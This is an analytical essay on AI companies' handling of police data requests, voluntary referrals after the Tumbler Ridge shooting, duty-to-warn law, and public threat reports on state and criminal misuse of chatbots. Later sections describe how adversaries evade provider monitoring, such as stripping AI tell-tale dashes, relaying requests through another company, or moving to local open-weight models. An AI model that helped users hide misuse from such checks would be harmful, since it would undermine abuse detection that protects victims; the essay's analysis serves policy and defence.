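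A warrant for everyone who had asked ChatGPT about the rare hashtag in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi might identify an operator, but it would also cover journalists, and Japanese speakers who wondered what the phrase meant. In 2023, the Justice Department made a similar demand of Google, seeking the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one in secret as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

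OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts unambiguously, which seems to rule out a warrant for everyone who typed a particular phrase. Pfefferkorn does not doubt the rule or OpenAI's technical ability to run such a search, but asks whether the company will refuse to do so. Geofence warrants grew from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020. Google adopted a more reliable defence against them in July 2025 by moving location histories onto users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

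An AI company could copy Google by storing less data or encrypting chats so that it can't read them, but it would then find fewer adversaries. Its investigators need much the same search tool to connect 50 accounts by their similar prompts as police need for a reverse warrant.

### How often governments ask

Most known requests are for account details. The figures for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the rest come from half-yearly reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

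| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total grew about 2.6-fold within half a year, from 309 to 794. The increase may reflect more users, more crime, or more police officers who have learned that OpenAI keeps chats. The numbers are still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts.

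In that half-year the company disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and for seven of the 20 others. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data while police obtained the necessary documents. Its transparency page, updated in July 2026, did not yet list a report for the first half of that year.

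These counts leave out a lot. American law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024. The number of requests also doesn't measure how many people they cover, since a single reverse warrant could cover thousands. And police often find chats on a suspect's phone without asking the provider. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that the Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and that the true number is probably higher.

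OpenAI normally notifies users before it gives their data to a government. Investigators who don't want an adversary to find out therefore usually need a court order that forbids the company from telling the user. OpenAI's policy is to notify the user once the order expires.

### Wiretaps and mail filters

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build their networks so they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, American officials disclosed that a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, called Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers. Among other things, the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

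The hackers also took ordinary call records, so a network without wiretap systems would not have been safe from them. But the wiretap systems were an especially valuable target. CALEA exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots. An AI company may still create a similar target if it builds a convenient tool for answering warrants. An intruder could use that tool to see which accounts investigators had noticed, or to search for dissidents.

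Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all incoming mail for information that US intelligence officials had specified. Yahoo's security staff discovered the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo, under a secret court order, had adapted its existing filter for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature associated with a foreign terrorist organisation. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading.

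AI companies already run classifiers on nearly every conversation, so a government might only need to have them add a category. A company could publish its list of categories and let an outside auditor check it against the software. This would protect users against quiet requests, but a secret order could forbid both the company and the auditor from disclosing a new category. The company's only recourse would then be to challenge the order in court.

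### Europe and Britain

European law treats communications as confidential by default. When the EU's confidentiality rules began to cover online messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages for child abuse images because it no longer had clear legal permission. The EU passed a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. A company that relies on such an exemption may have to switch off a working safety system if legislators don't agree to renew it.

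The exemption concerns services that people use to communicate with each other, so a private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside the rules that made the exemption necessary. The GDPR applies instead, and a provider has to justify its scanning under that law's rules on purpose and data minimisation. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a position that dropped compulsory scanning and favoured permanently allowing voluntary scanning.

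Chatbots fit more easily into Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, because its definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing", which describes a prompt fairly well. To intercept content, the authorities generally need a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a senior judge, whereas American police need only a judge's approval.

The British government can also secretly order a company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. In January 2025, it reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users the following month. America's intelligence chief announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users. An AI company that encrypts chats so that it can't read them could receive a similar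 order.

OpenAI's policy on government requests depends on which of its companies serves the user. Its Irish company serves most of Europe and requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. Its American company serves British users and may answer a foreign government's request directly if doing so is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the government must use a treaty or a similar agreement. If a police force that harasses dissidents formally requests their chats, the human rights condition gives OpenAI a reason to refuse.

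| Precedent | Lesson for AI companies | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|
| *Smith* (1979) | Account and connection records get less protection than content | Callers had to give the telephone company only a number, but chatbot users have to give the company their words |
| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Handing over data under an order and volunteering it need separate rules | Congress had in mind companies that carry or store other people's messages, not ones whose software answers them |
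| *Warshak* (2010) | Police should need a warrant for prompts and files | AI companies announce much broader monitoring, and some train models on chats |
| *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026) | People can use a company's service without giving up their privacy towards the state | A phone records its owner's location automatically, while users decide what to tell a chatbot |
| *Ackerman* (2016) and *Wilson* (2021) | An employee should read what the company reports, and police should get a warrant for the rest | A hash match identifies a known file, while a classifier guesses at meaning |
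| CALEA (1994) | Intruders can exploit access that companies build for the police | Carriers had to add wiretap systems, while AI companies already store readable chats for their own use |
| Yahoo's mail filter (2015) | A government can redirect a filter that a company built for its own purposes | Yahoo's filter reportedly looked for one digital signature, while a language model can look for an opinion in any wording |

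## Deciding when to report a user to the police

A warrant is useful only if the police already know what they are looking for. When a provider learns of a danger first, it can report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a *referral*. OpenAI's decision not to make a referral in one case in a small Canadian town has led to new rules, lawsuits and a bill in Parliament.

### Tumbler Ridge

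In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that police said she had also injured about 25 people, and that OpenAI confirmed it had flagged and banned the account.

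After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The company has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, set out these facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She explained that the reviewers in June had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that the company would have referred the account reviewed in June under the new criteria.

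The danger still has to be credible and imminent, so the formal standard has hardly changed, but reviewers no longer need to find most of a plan in the chat to conclude that it has been met. O'Leary knew about the killings when writing, though, and warning signs are easier to recognise when one knows what followed.

Other parts of the story come from press reports and people suing OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police, but company leaders decided against it. The law firm Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats this account, but it is an advertisement seeking clients among the victims' families. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who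 overruled the safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the second claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement among staff. What OpenAI should change depends on whether there was any. If reviewers misread an ambiguous account, the company needed better criteria. If executives overruled people who had read the chats and wanted to call the police, it also needed different people to make the decision. The chats would help outsiders judge, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* suggests that more of them may become public. Even then, nobody will know whether a police visit in June would have prevented a shooting the following February.

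### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the company's new process. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass it on for a deeper investigation. Investigators then assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others.

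The statement does not list the structured criteria. It says users can appeal a ban but mentions no way to contest a referral, so a user may not learn of the referral until officers arrive. The process also depends on enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

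On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to arrests.

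Governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI now appears to warn the police much more often than they contact it in an emergency. In the same six months, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse. Those reports are compulsory, and many can start from an automatic hash match. A person usually has to judge a threat of violence, and in most of the world OpenAI can decide for itself whether to report it.

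Outsiders cannot tell from the number of referrals alone whether OpenAI's threshold is right. They would also need to know how many referrals led police to a real danger, and how often OpenAI reviewed a user, made no referral, and later saw in the news that the person had attacked someone. If police found a real danger in 190 of 200 cases, OpenAI would probably be reporting only the most obvious users and missing others. If they found one in only five, officers would have visited 195 people who posed no threat, though that might still be worthwhile if the five were about to kill someone.

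OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. It has said the report will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or their outcomes.

### What happened to the people reported

To support its claim that referrals were disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. In the first, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August a court left him free but required him to wear an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. His guilt has not yet been established.

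Counting back 54 days from 13 August gives 20 June, so this referral probably came in the second quarter and is not one of the 200.

The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies could show that he and ChatGPT were writing a story, that ChatGPT had steered the conversation towards violence, or that he kept planning after it urged him to get help. ChatGPT's answers to those messages would have revealed little more about his private life and could have helped either side, though leaving them out may have looked like a way to share less data.

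The second case concerned cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking is often easier to check than a threat a user typed only to a chatbot, because the victim may have messages, call records or photographs. The police can then use the chats to support that evidence, whereas in a case like the Brazilian one, the chats may be most of the evidence.

Anthropic has made referrals too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases about six weeks apart. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

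In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

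Both reports seem reasonable, since each user had mentioned a gun and a target. But Anthropic does not publish a threshold for referrals, as Brinsa points out, so outsiders cannot tell why the first one took more than three days. Either Anthropic thought the man was about to attack and was slow to report him, or it reports some threats that it does not consider imminent, and users cannot know which threats those are. The company was also the intended victim in that case, and the public cannot check whether it would act the same way for a stranger.

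### The duty to warn

Seven families of Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports 30 more suits from people including staff and students at the school. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the victims' and families' cases.

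People who want companies to report more users argue that such attacks are sometimes foreseeable. Someone may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a parent or a friend, and if an employee has read it, the company can hardly claim it had no warning. California law already holds psychotherapists to this standard.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended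 victim.

The precedent supports a duty for AI companies less directly than it may seem, because the court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has professional training, knows who the patient is and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only text from one of hundreds of millions of users. A court would have to decide that using a chatbot somewhat like a therapist, as many people do, creates a similar relationship.

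The duty also depends largely on whether there is an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if the county released him. The county released him, and he killed a child within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, because he had not identified a particular child. *Tarasoff* therefore offers little support for reporting a user who has described violence without a target, though OpenAI's new criteria allow such reports.

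The therapist in *Tarasoff* called the police, but that did not protect the victim. A company that knows whom a user intends to attack should therefore consider also warning that person.

If courts make companies liable for threats their staff have read, some companies may choose to read less. They could block staff from reading conversations or dismiss more flags automatically. A legal duty would work better if it also covered careless failure to review serious flags, but judges would then have to decide how much monitoring of private conversations is enough.

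### False alarms and silence

A simple calculation shows why people who agree about the facts of a case can disagree about reporting it. A referral does more good than harm on average if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the user would attack, q is the chance that the police would then prevent it, L is the harm of the attack, and C is the harm of a needless police visit.

Suppose the police would stop one in four of the attacks referred to them, and a needless visit does a thousandth as much harm as an attack. Referring flagged users is then worthwhile if they include at least one real attacker for every 250 harmless users. If a needless visit is ten times as harmful, they must include at least one for every 25. Real attackers are rare enough that most flagged users may be harmless at either threshold, so the decision depends heavily on how the police behave when they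 visit.

OpenAI used a version of this argument to defend its June decision. Shankar reports in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* that the company warned of "over-enforcement", which could distress young people and invade their privacy. Many police visits will lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, but some end much more seriously. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a stranger made a hoax call about a hostage. Somebody could attempt the same hoax through a chatbot by opening an account in an enemy's name and typing threats until the provider called the police.

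A lower threshold may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Most people who have such thoughts never act on them, and a chatbot can suggest a crisis line only to someone who mentions them. Some evidence of this effect comes from therapists' patients. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted laws based on *Tarasoff*, and reported in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. This is one study of a crime with many causes, and chatbot users may behave differently, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

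Two weeks after the shooting, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) warned Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that compulsory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They said it would also rely on a last resort instead of safer design. They thought OpenAI's worry about police arriving at a young person's door was "not entirely unreasonable", but wanted public rules to settle the matter instead of one company's executives.

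OpenAI's policy allows less drastic responses than calling the police. The company already notifies some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A visit from a friend may help more than one from a police officer, unless the user is a danger to that friend.

### Article 18 and Bill C-34

In the European Union, the law may require a company to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must promptly tell the authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has.

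The state concerned may be the one where the crime is likely to take place, or where the suspect or victim is. If the company cannot identify that state, it must tell Europol (the EU's police agency), the authorities in the state where it is established or has its legal representative, or both.

Article 18 does not require the danger to be imminent. If OpenAI's reviewers had read the same chats from a user in France and suspected that an attack was likely at some point, they would apparently have had to report the chats. American law's emergency exception covers only dangers that require disclosure without delay. That may be one reason OpenAI's threshold still includes imminence.

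Article 18 may not cover chatbots. It applies to hosting services, which store information supplied by users at their request. This definition fits saved chats and uploaded files fairly well, but legislators mainly had web hosts and social networks in mind. OpenAI publishes yearly transparency reports under the Act, so it seems to accept that the Act covers at least part of its service. The Act imposes no general duty to look for crimes. A company has to report what it becomes aware of, and a classifier's score that nobody has read may not count as awareness.

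Canada's government has chosen to make companies disclose how they handle police notifications rather than require them to notify the police. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, if any, for notifying the police of a risk that a user will kill or seriously injure someone. They would also have to disclose how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the public would normally see the numbers but not the circumstances. For Canadian cases, these disclosures would supply much of the information missing from OpenAI's October announcement.

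The bill would also require chatbots to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and to direct that user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. The new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

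| Rule | What triggers it | Must the danger be imminent? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's practice in June 2025 | Credible planning of serious violence | Yes | OpenAI tells the police |
| OpenAI's current practice | A credible risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | Yes | OpenAI tells the police |
| *Tarasoff* | A patient's serious threat to an identifiable person | No | The therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person |
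| Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | No | The company must tell the authorities |
| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No | The company must disclose how it decides and how often it notifies the police |

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that the bill goes too far, because vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies overcautious. Published figures could add to this pressure, because a company that reported nobody might look negligent. But the bill does not oblige companies to search for harmful content, as Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) notes.

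The bill had still not passed on 19 November, when a paediatrician and other experts urged MPs to hurry, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated ChatGPT's use of personal information. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found the complaint well founded but conditionally resolved after OpenAI agreed to changes. He treated a company's duty to disclose risks as "a separate issue", according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. British Columbia's commissioner is investigating matters related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

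### When the police are the adversary

The police can't be assumed to protect the victim when the user has ties to them. Most of this debate makes that assumption, which is usually fair when a lone user in Canada threatens a school. But one user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on the harassment of dissidents, and a referral to that user's local police might have gone to the user's own colleagues.

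In such a case the provider should contact the police where the victims live, or a national agency that handles foreign interference. It should also consider what the report contains, because a file that lists a dissident's relatives in China could endanger them if it leaks, and police in some countries cooperate closely with the government the dissident fled. The victim may know better than the provider which officials are safe to talk to. A warning also has to be believable, since operators in the Chinese campaign had posed as American immigration officials.

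State operations usually leave the provider more time to decide. A campaign of fake obituaries and abusive replies may last for years, so the provider can spend a week checking who is behind it before telling anyone. But if a status report mentions a plan to abduct somebody on Thursday, the provider should call the police near the victim, just as it would if a lone gunman had made a threat.

A uniform global threshold is also dangerous because some governments treat angry words about an official as terrorism, and a reviewer who reported them to the local police could send a harmless critic to prison. OpenAI already considers human rights norms when a foreign government requests data, and it has even more reason to consider them before volunteering it. Sending every report through the FBI does not solve the problem, because the provider may have little control over where its information goes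 after that. The FBI forwarded the Brazilian farmer's case to his government.

### A procedure for referrals

A provider could take each case through seven steps. The first three help it decide whether and how quickly to make a referral, and the other four apply once it has decided.

1. *Severity.* Reviewers ask whether the act would kill or seriously injure someone. If it would not, as with a smear campaign or a stolen drone design, the provider can warn the target and share indicators instead.
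2. *Credibility.* They look for signs that cost the user some effort, such as buying a weapon, finding an address or returning after a ban. They also look for signs of fiction, research or a stolen account. A second reviewer reads the conversation without knowing what the first one concluded, and a behavioural expert helps if they disagree.
3. *Imminence.* If an attack may be hours away, the provider calls the police immediately, including at weekends. If it may be months away, the provider has time for a second opinion and legal advice, but should not drop a severe and credible threat just because it has no date.
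4. *Recipient.* The provider chooses an authority that can protect the intended victim and is unlikely to abuse the information, and states in writing that it should not pass the information on without asking. If the provider knows who the victim is, it considers warning that person too.
5. *Minimum data.* It sends the threatening messages, the model's replies, enough context to understand them, and whatever officers need to find the user. It preserves the rest of the account, so that the police can seek a warrant for it and a defence lawyer can ask for it.
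6. *Record.* It writes down who decided, on what evidence and under which version of the criteria, along with any objections from staff. It does the same when it decides not to make a referral. An executive who overrules the reviewers has to sign the reasons.
7. *Later review.* The provider asks the police what they found and tells the user about the referral once this is safe. An independent reviewer checks a sample of cases, including some in which nobody called the police.

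The last step should also cover old cases whenever the criteria change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts on its criteria "several months" before her letter, and so before the shooting. If the company had then applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned for violence, it might have found the June account in time to report it.

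## Publishing findings and how adversaries respond

Anyone can read a public threat report, including the people it describes, whereas a referral goes to one police force. In February 2026, OpenAI published a translated excerpt from the Cambodian romance scammers' status report. OpenAI had removed the victims' details, but whoever wrote the report would still have recognised the excerpt immediately.

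### What each side learns

A public report helps other companies recognise an adversary they have also seen. In mid-2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z". Anthropic exposed one the following year, and OpenAI realised that the same people were behind both. Nimmo and colleagues credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection. In another case, the security company Trellix had published findings on hackers attacking South Korean embassies, so OpenAI's investigators could see that Korean-language ChatGPT accounts resembled those hackers.

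Reports from different companies can also fill each other's gaps. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers were using hotel wifi to deliver malware, and named the method CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic connected CaptiveCrunch to GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking spies who had used Claude, and listed the group's malware by name.

Adversaries learn from published reports too. A banned user may know only that their account has stopped working, but a report confirms that someone read their files and may reveal which mistake helped investigators most. Operators who haven't been caught can learn from the same report.

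Some clues stay useful after publication longer than others. In an October 2025 talk, Nimmo recalled that around the end of 2023, investigators could find fake social media accounts by searching for the phrase "as an AI language model". The search stopped being useful once the phrase became an internet joke. He also described an early kind of AI-generated profile picture in which the eyes were always in the same place. Operators who used those pictures could not easily fix this, and Nimmo says the investigators who studied them can still spot one across a room. A company therefore risks much less by publishing a clue that adversaries could remove only by changing how they work than by publishing one they can delete in a second.

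Publicity may please some adversaries. The Russian operatives of "Dark Clark" liked to take credit in their reports to a superior, so they may have been glad to quote OpenAI's high rating of their impact.

### How much four companies publish

OpenAI usually writes about individual operations and shows what they posted. Its case study on the Russian operation "Stop News" included the address of the operation's African news site and screenshots of its videos. But OpenAI often omits the number of accounts it banned, and it shares many technical indicators with other companies without publishing them.

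Anthropic publishes more technical detail. Its September 2026 report gives three aliases of a French-speaking criminal and the address of the criminal's shop for stolen payment cards, which imitated a French police website. The report mostly describes victims by type, such as "an airline". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic said even less about five biology cases and withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents. The users in those cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, so naming them could have ruined innocent people.

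Google's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, sorted hostile users of Gemini by country and known hacking group. It found that Iranian groups used Gemini the most. Google mostly summarised what the groups had asked for, so readers could not follow any single operation from plan to result. Its later reports named malware that queries AI models while it runs.

Microsoft's February 2024 report, published alongside OpenAI's, covered five state-linked groups and gave a short list of each group's uses of AI. It also proposed labels for the ways hackers use AI, and OpenAI was still using them in October 2025. Google and Microsoft sell threat intelligence, so their paying customers may receive some of what the public reports leave out.

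| Company | What it tends to publish | What it tends to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named operations, sample posts, redacted documents, a rating of impact | Number of accounts, many technical indicators |
| Anthropic | Aliases, malware names, indicators, step-by-step accounts of attacks | Victims' names, details of biology cases |
| Google | Activity by country and hacking group, names of new malware | Most prompts and users' documents |
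| Microsoft | Known groups and the techniques they tried | Most prompts and account details |

None of the four explains its classifiers in much detail. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic announced a faster way to detect similar activity but, as Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* pointed out, did not specify how it works. This keeps both outsiders and future extortionists from judging how good the method is.

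The companies also differ in how long they wait to publish. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. Its September 2026 report covers accounts it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, so some cases may have been nine months old. OpenAI's recent reports, which each cover one or two operations, can come out sooner, but the delay isn't always clear. OpenAI said only that it had "recently" banned the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute.

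### Cleaning up and moving away

Adversaries who learn that a provider reads their uploads can remove the revealing parts or take the work elsewhere. There is little evidence of such removal, partly because it leaves little to find when it succeeds.

The best-known example of cleaning involves text that adversaries publish rather than upload. Scammers in Cambodia had ChatGPT remove long dashes from its answers, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. The scammers wanted to hide their use of ChatGPT from victims, but OpenAI could see the request in the prompt. Nimmo says that other operators seem to delete the dashes by hand and leave garbled sentences, which gives investigators a new clue.

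Nimmo has also noticed that recent Chinese operations on ChatGPT use fewer fake accounts than Spamouflage did and take more care over each. He suggests, as a hypothesis, that the operators got tired of losing a thousand accounts at once. If he is right, they were adapting more to social networks' bans than to anything an AI company had published.

There is better evidence of displacement. After OpenAI banned the "A2Z" operators, they apparently tried to return a couple of times and then gave up. Their social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks, then resumed posting text that OpenAI's models had not written. A few months later, Anthropic announced that it had caught the same operation. Nimmo does not know where the operators went after that.

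OpenAI exposed the "Stop News" operation in October 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. The operators wrote video scripts in Russian, split them into two-sentence pieces, and had ChatGPT turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. They then had ChatGPT translate the scripts into French. As far as OpenAI could tell, the operators made the videos with another company's tool, but OpenAI could not identify which one.

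"Stop News" drew a small audience even with the new tools. Its TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers, and its 56 videos averaged 105 likes. One caption contained a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so someone probably transcribed the soundtrack without knowing French well. An operation that passes work between several tools has more chances to make such mistakes.

"Stop News" may also have responded to publicity. It made unusually many AI images in 2024, but by 2025 it rarely used ChatGPT to make them. The French agency VIGINUM found that its use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The timing suggests that exposure mattered, but OpenAI had also banned the accounts that made the images, and the operators may have decided that video was more popular.

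Honest users choose different tools for different jobs, so adversaries' use of several tools does not by itself show that they are trying to avoid a company's investigators. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that in the cases OpenAI found, adversaries typically planned in ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plans. For instance, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers asked ChatGPT how they might use DeepSeek to automate phishing, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were worried about OpenAI's investigators.

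An adversary who switches to another company's chatbot may not escape American investigators. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. According to The Next Web, some of the requests that Chinese companies relayed exposed sensitive data, including working login details connected to a Russian defence agency. Whoever typed those details presumably did not know that Anthropic would receive them.

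### What it costs to switch

Adversaries can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

For office work, that gap hardly matters. A model months or even years out of date can translate a message, shorten a status report or write 50 angry comments about electricity prices. The Chinese police user claimed that colleagues were already running such models locally.

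The gap matters more to hackers who want an AI to work through a break-in by itself, but Anthropic's September report suggests they may not need the best model. Apart from one distillation case, all the misuse it describes involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's stronger safeguards on those two may have kept adversaries away, so the report doesn't show which model they would have preferred. It does show that spies and extortionists could do serious damage with a less capable model, which open-weight models may soon match if they haven't already.

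Adversaries who switch to the largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and somebody who can maintain it. A police department can probably afford both, but a freelance propagandist may prefer a monthly subscription. An adversary can rent a server instead, though the rental company will then hold payment and connection records.

Some adversaries build a system with one AI model and run it on others. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not affect the finished system. The developers of the "Peer Review" tool divided their work between models in a similar way.

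### Why operators keep uploading reports

Public reports do not seem to have quickly made adversaries careful about uploading internal paperwork. GBH reported in June 2025 on performance reviews that OpenAI had found, so adversaries could have known that OpenAI could find such documents. Yet "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and Bot Mutiny describes one claim in them about an email from May 2026. The operatives were therefore still uploading internal reports at least 27 months after OpenAI and Microsoft began publishing their reports on adversaries.

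Ignorance may explain some of this. A clerk in a provincial office has little reason to read English-language threat reports. But OpenAI had already banned the operators of "Stop News" and "A2Z", so they can't have been ignorant, and they still tried to return. Users in the Chinese campaign that OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs" had ChatGPT edit work reports, while accounts that were probably part of the same network told the public that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. Different people may have done the two jobs, but somebody in the network had at least thought about the data ChatGPT holds.

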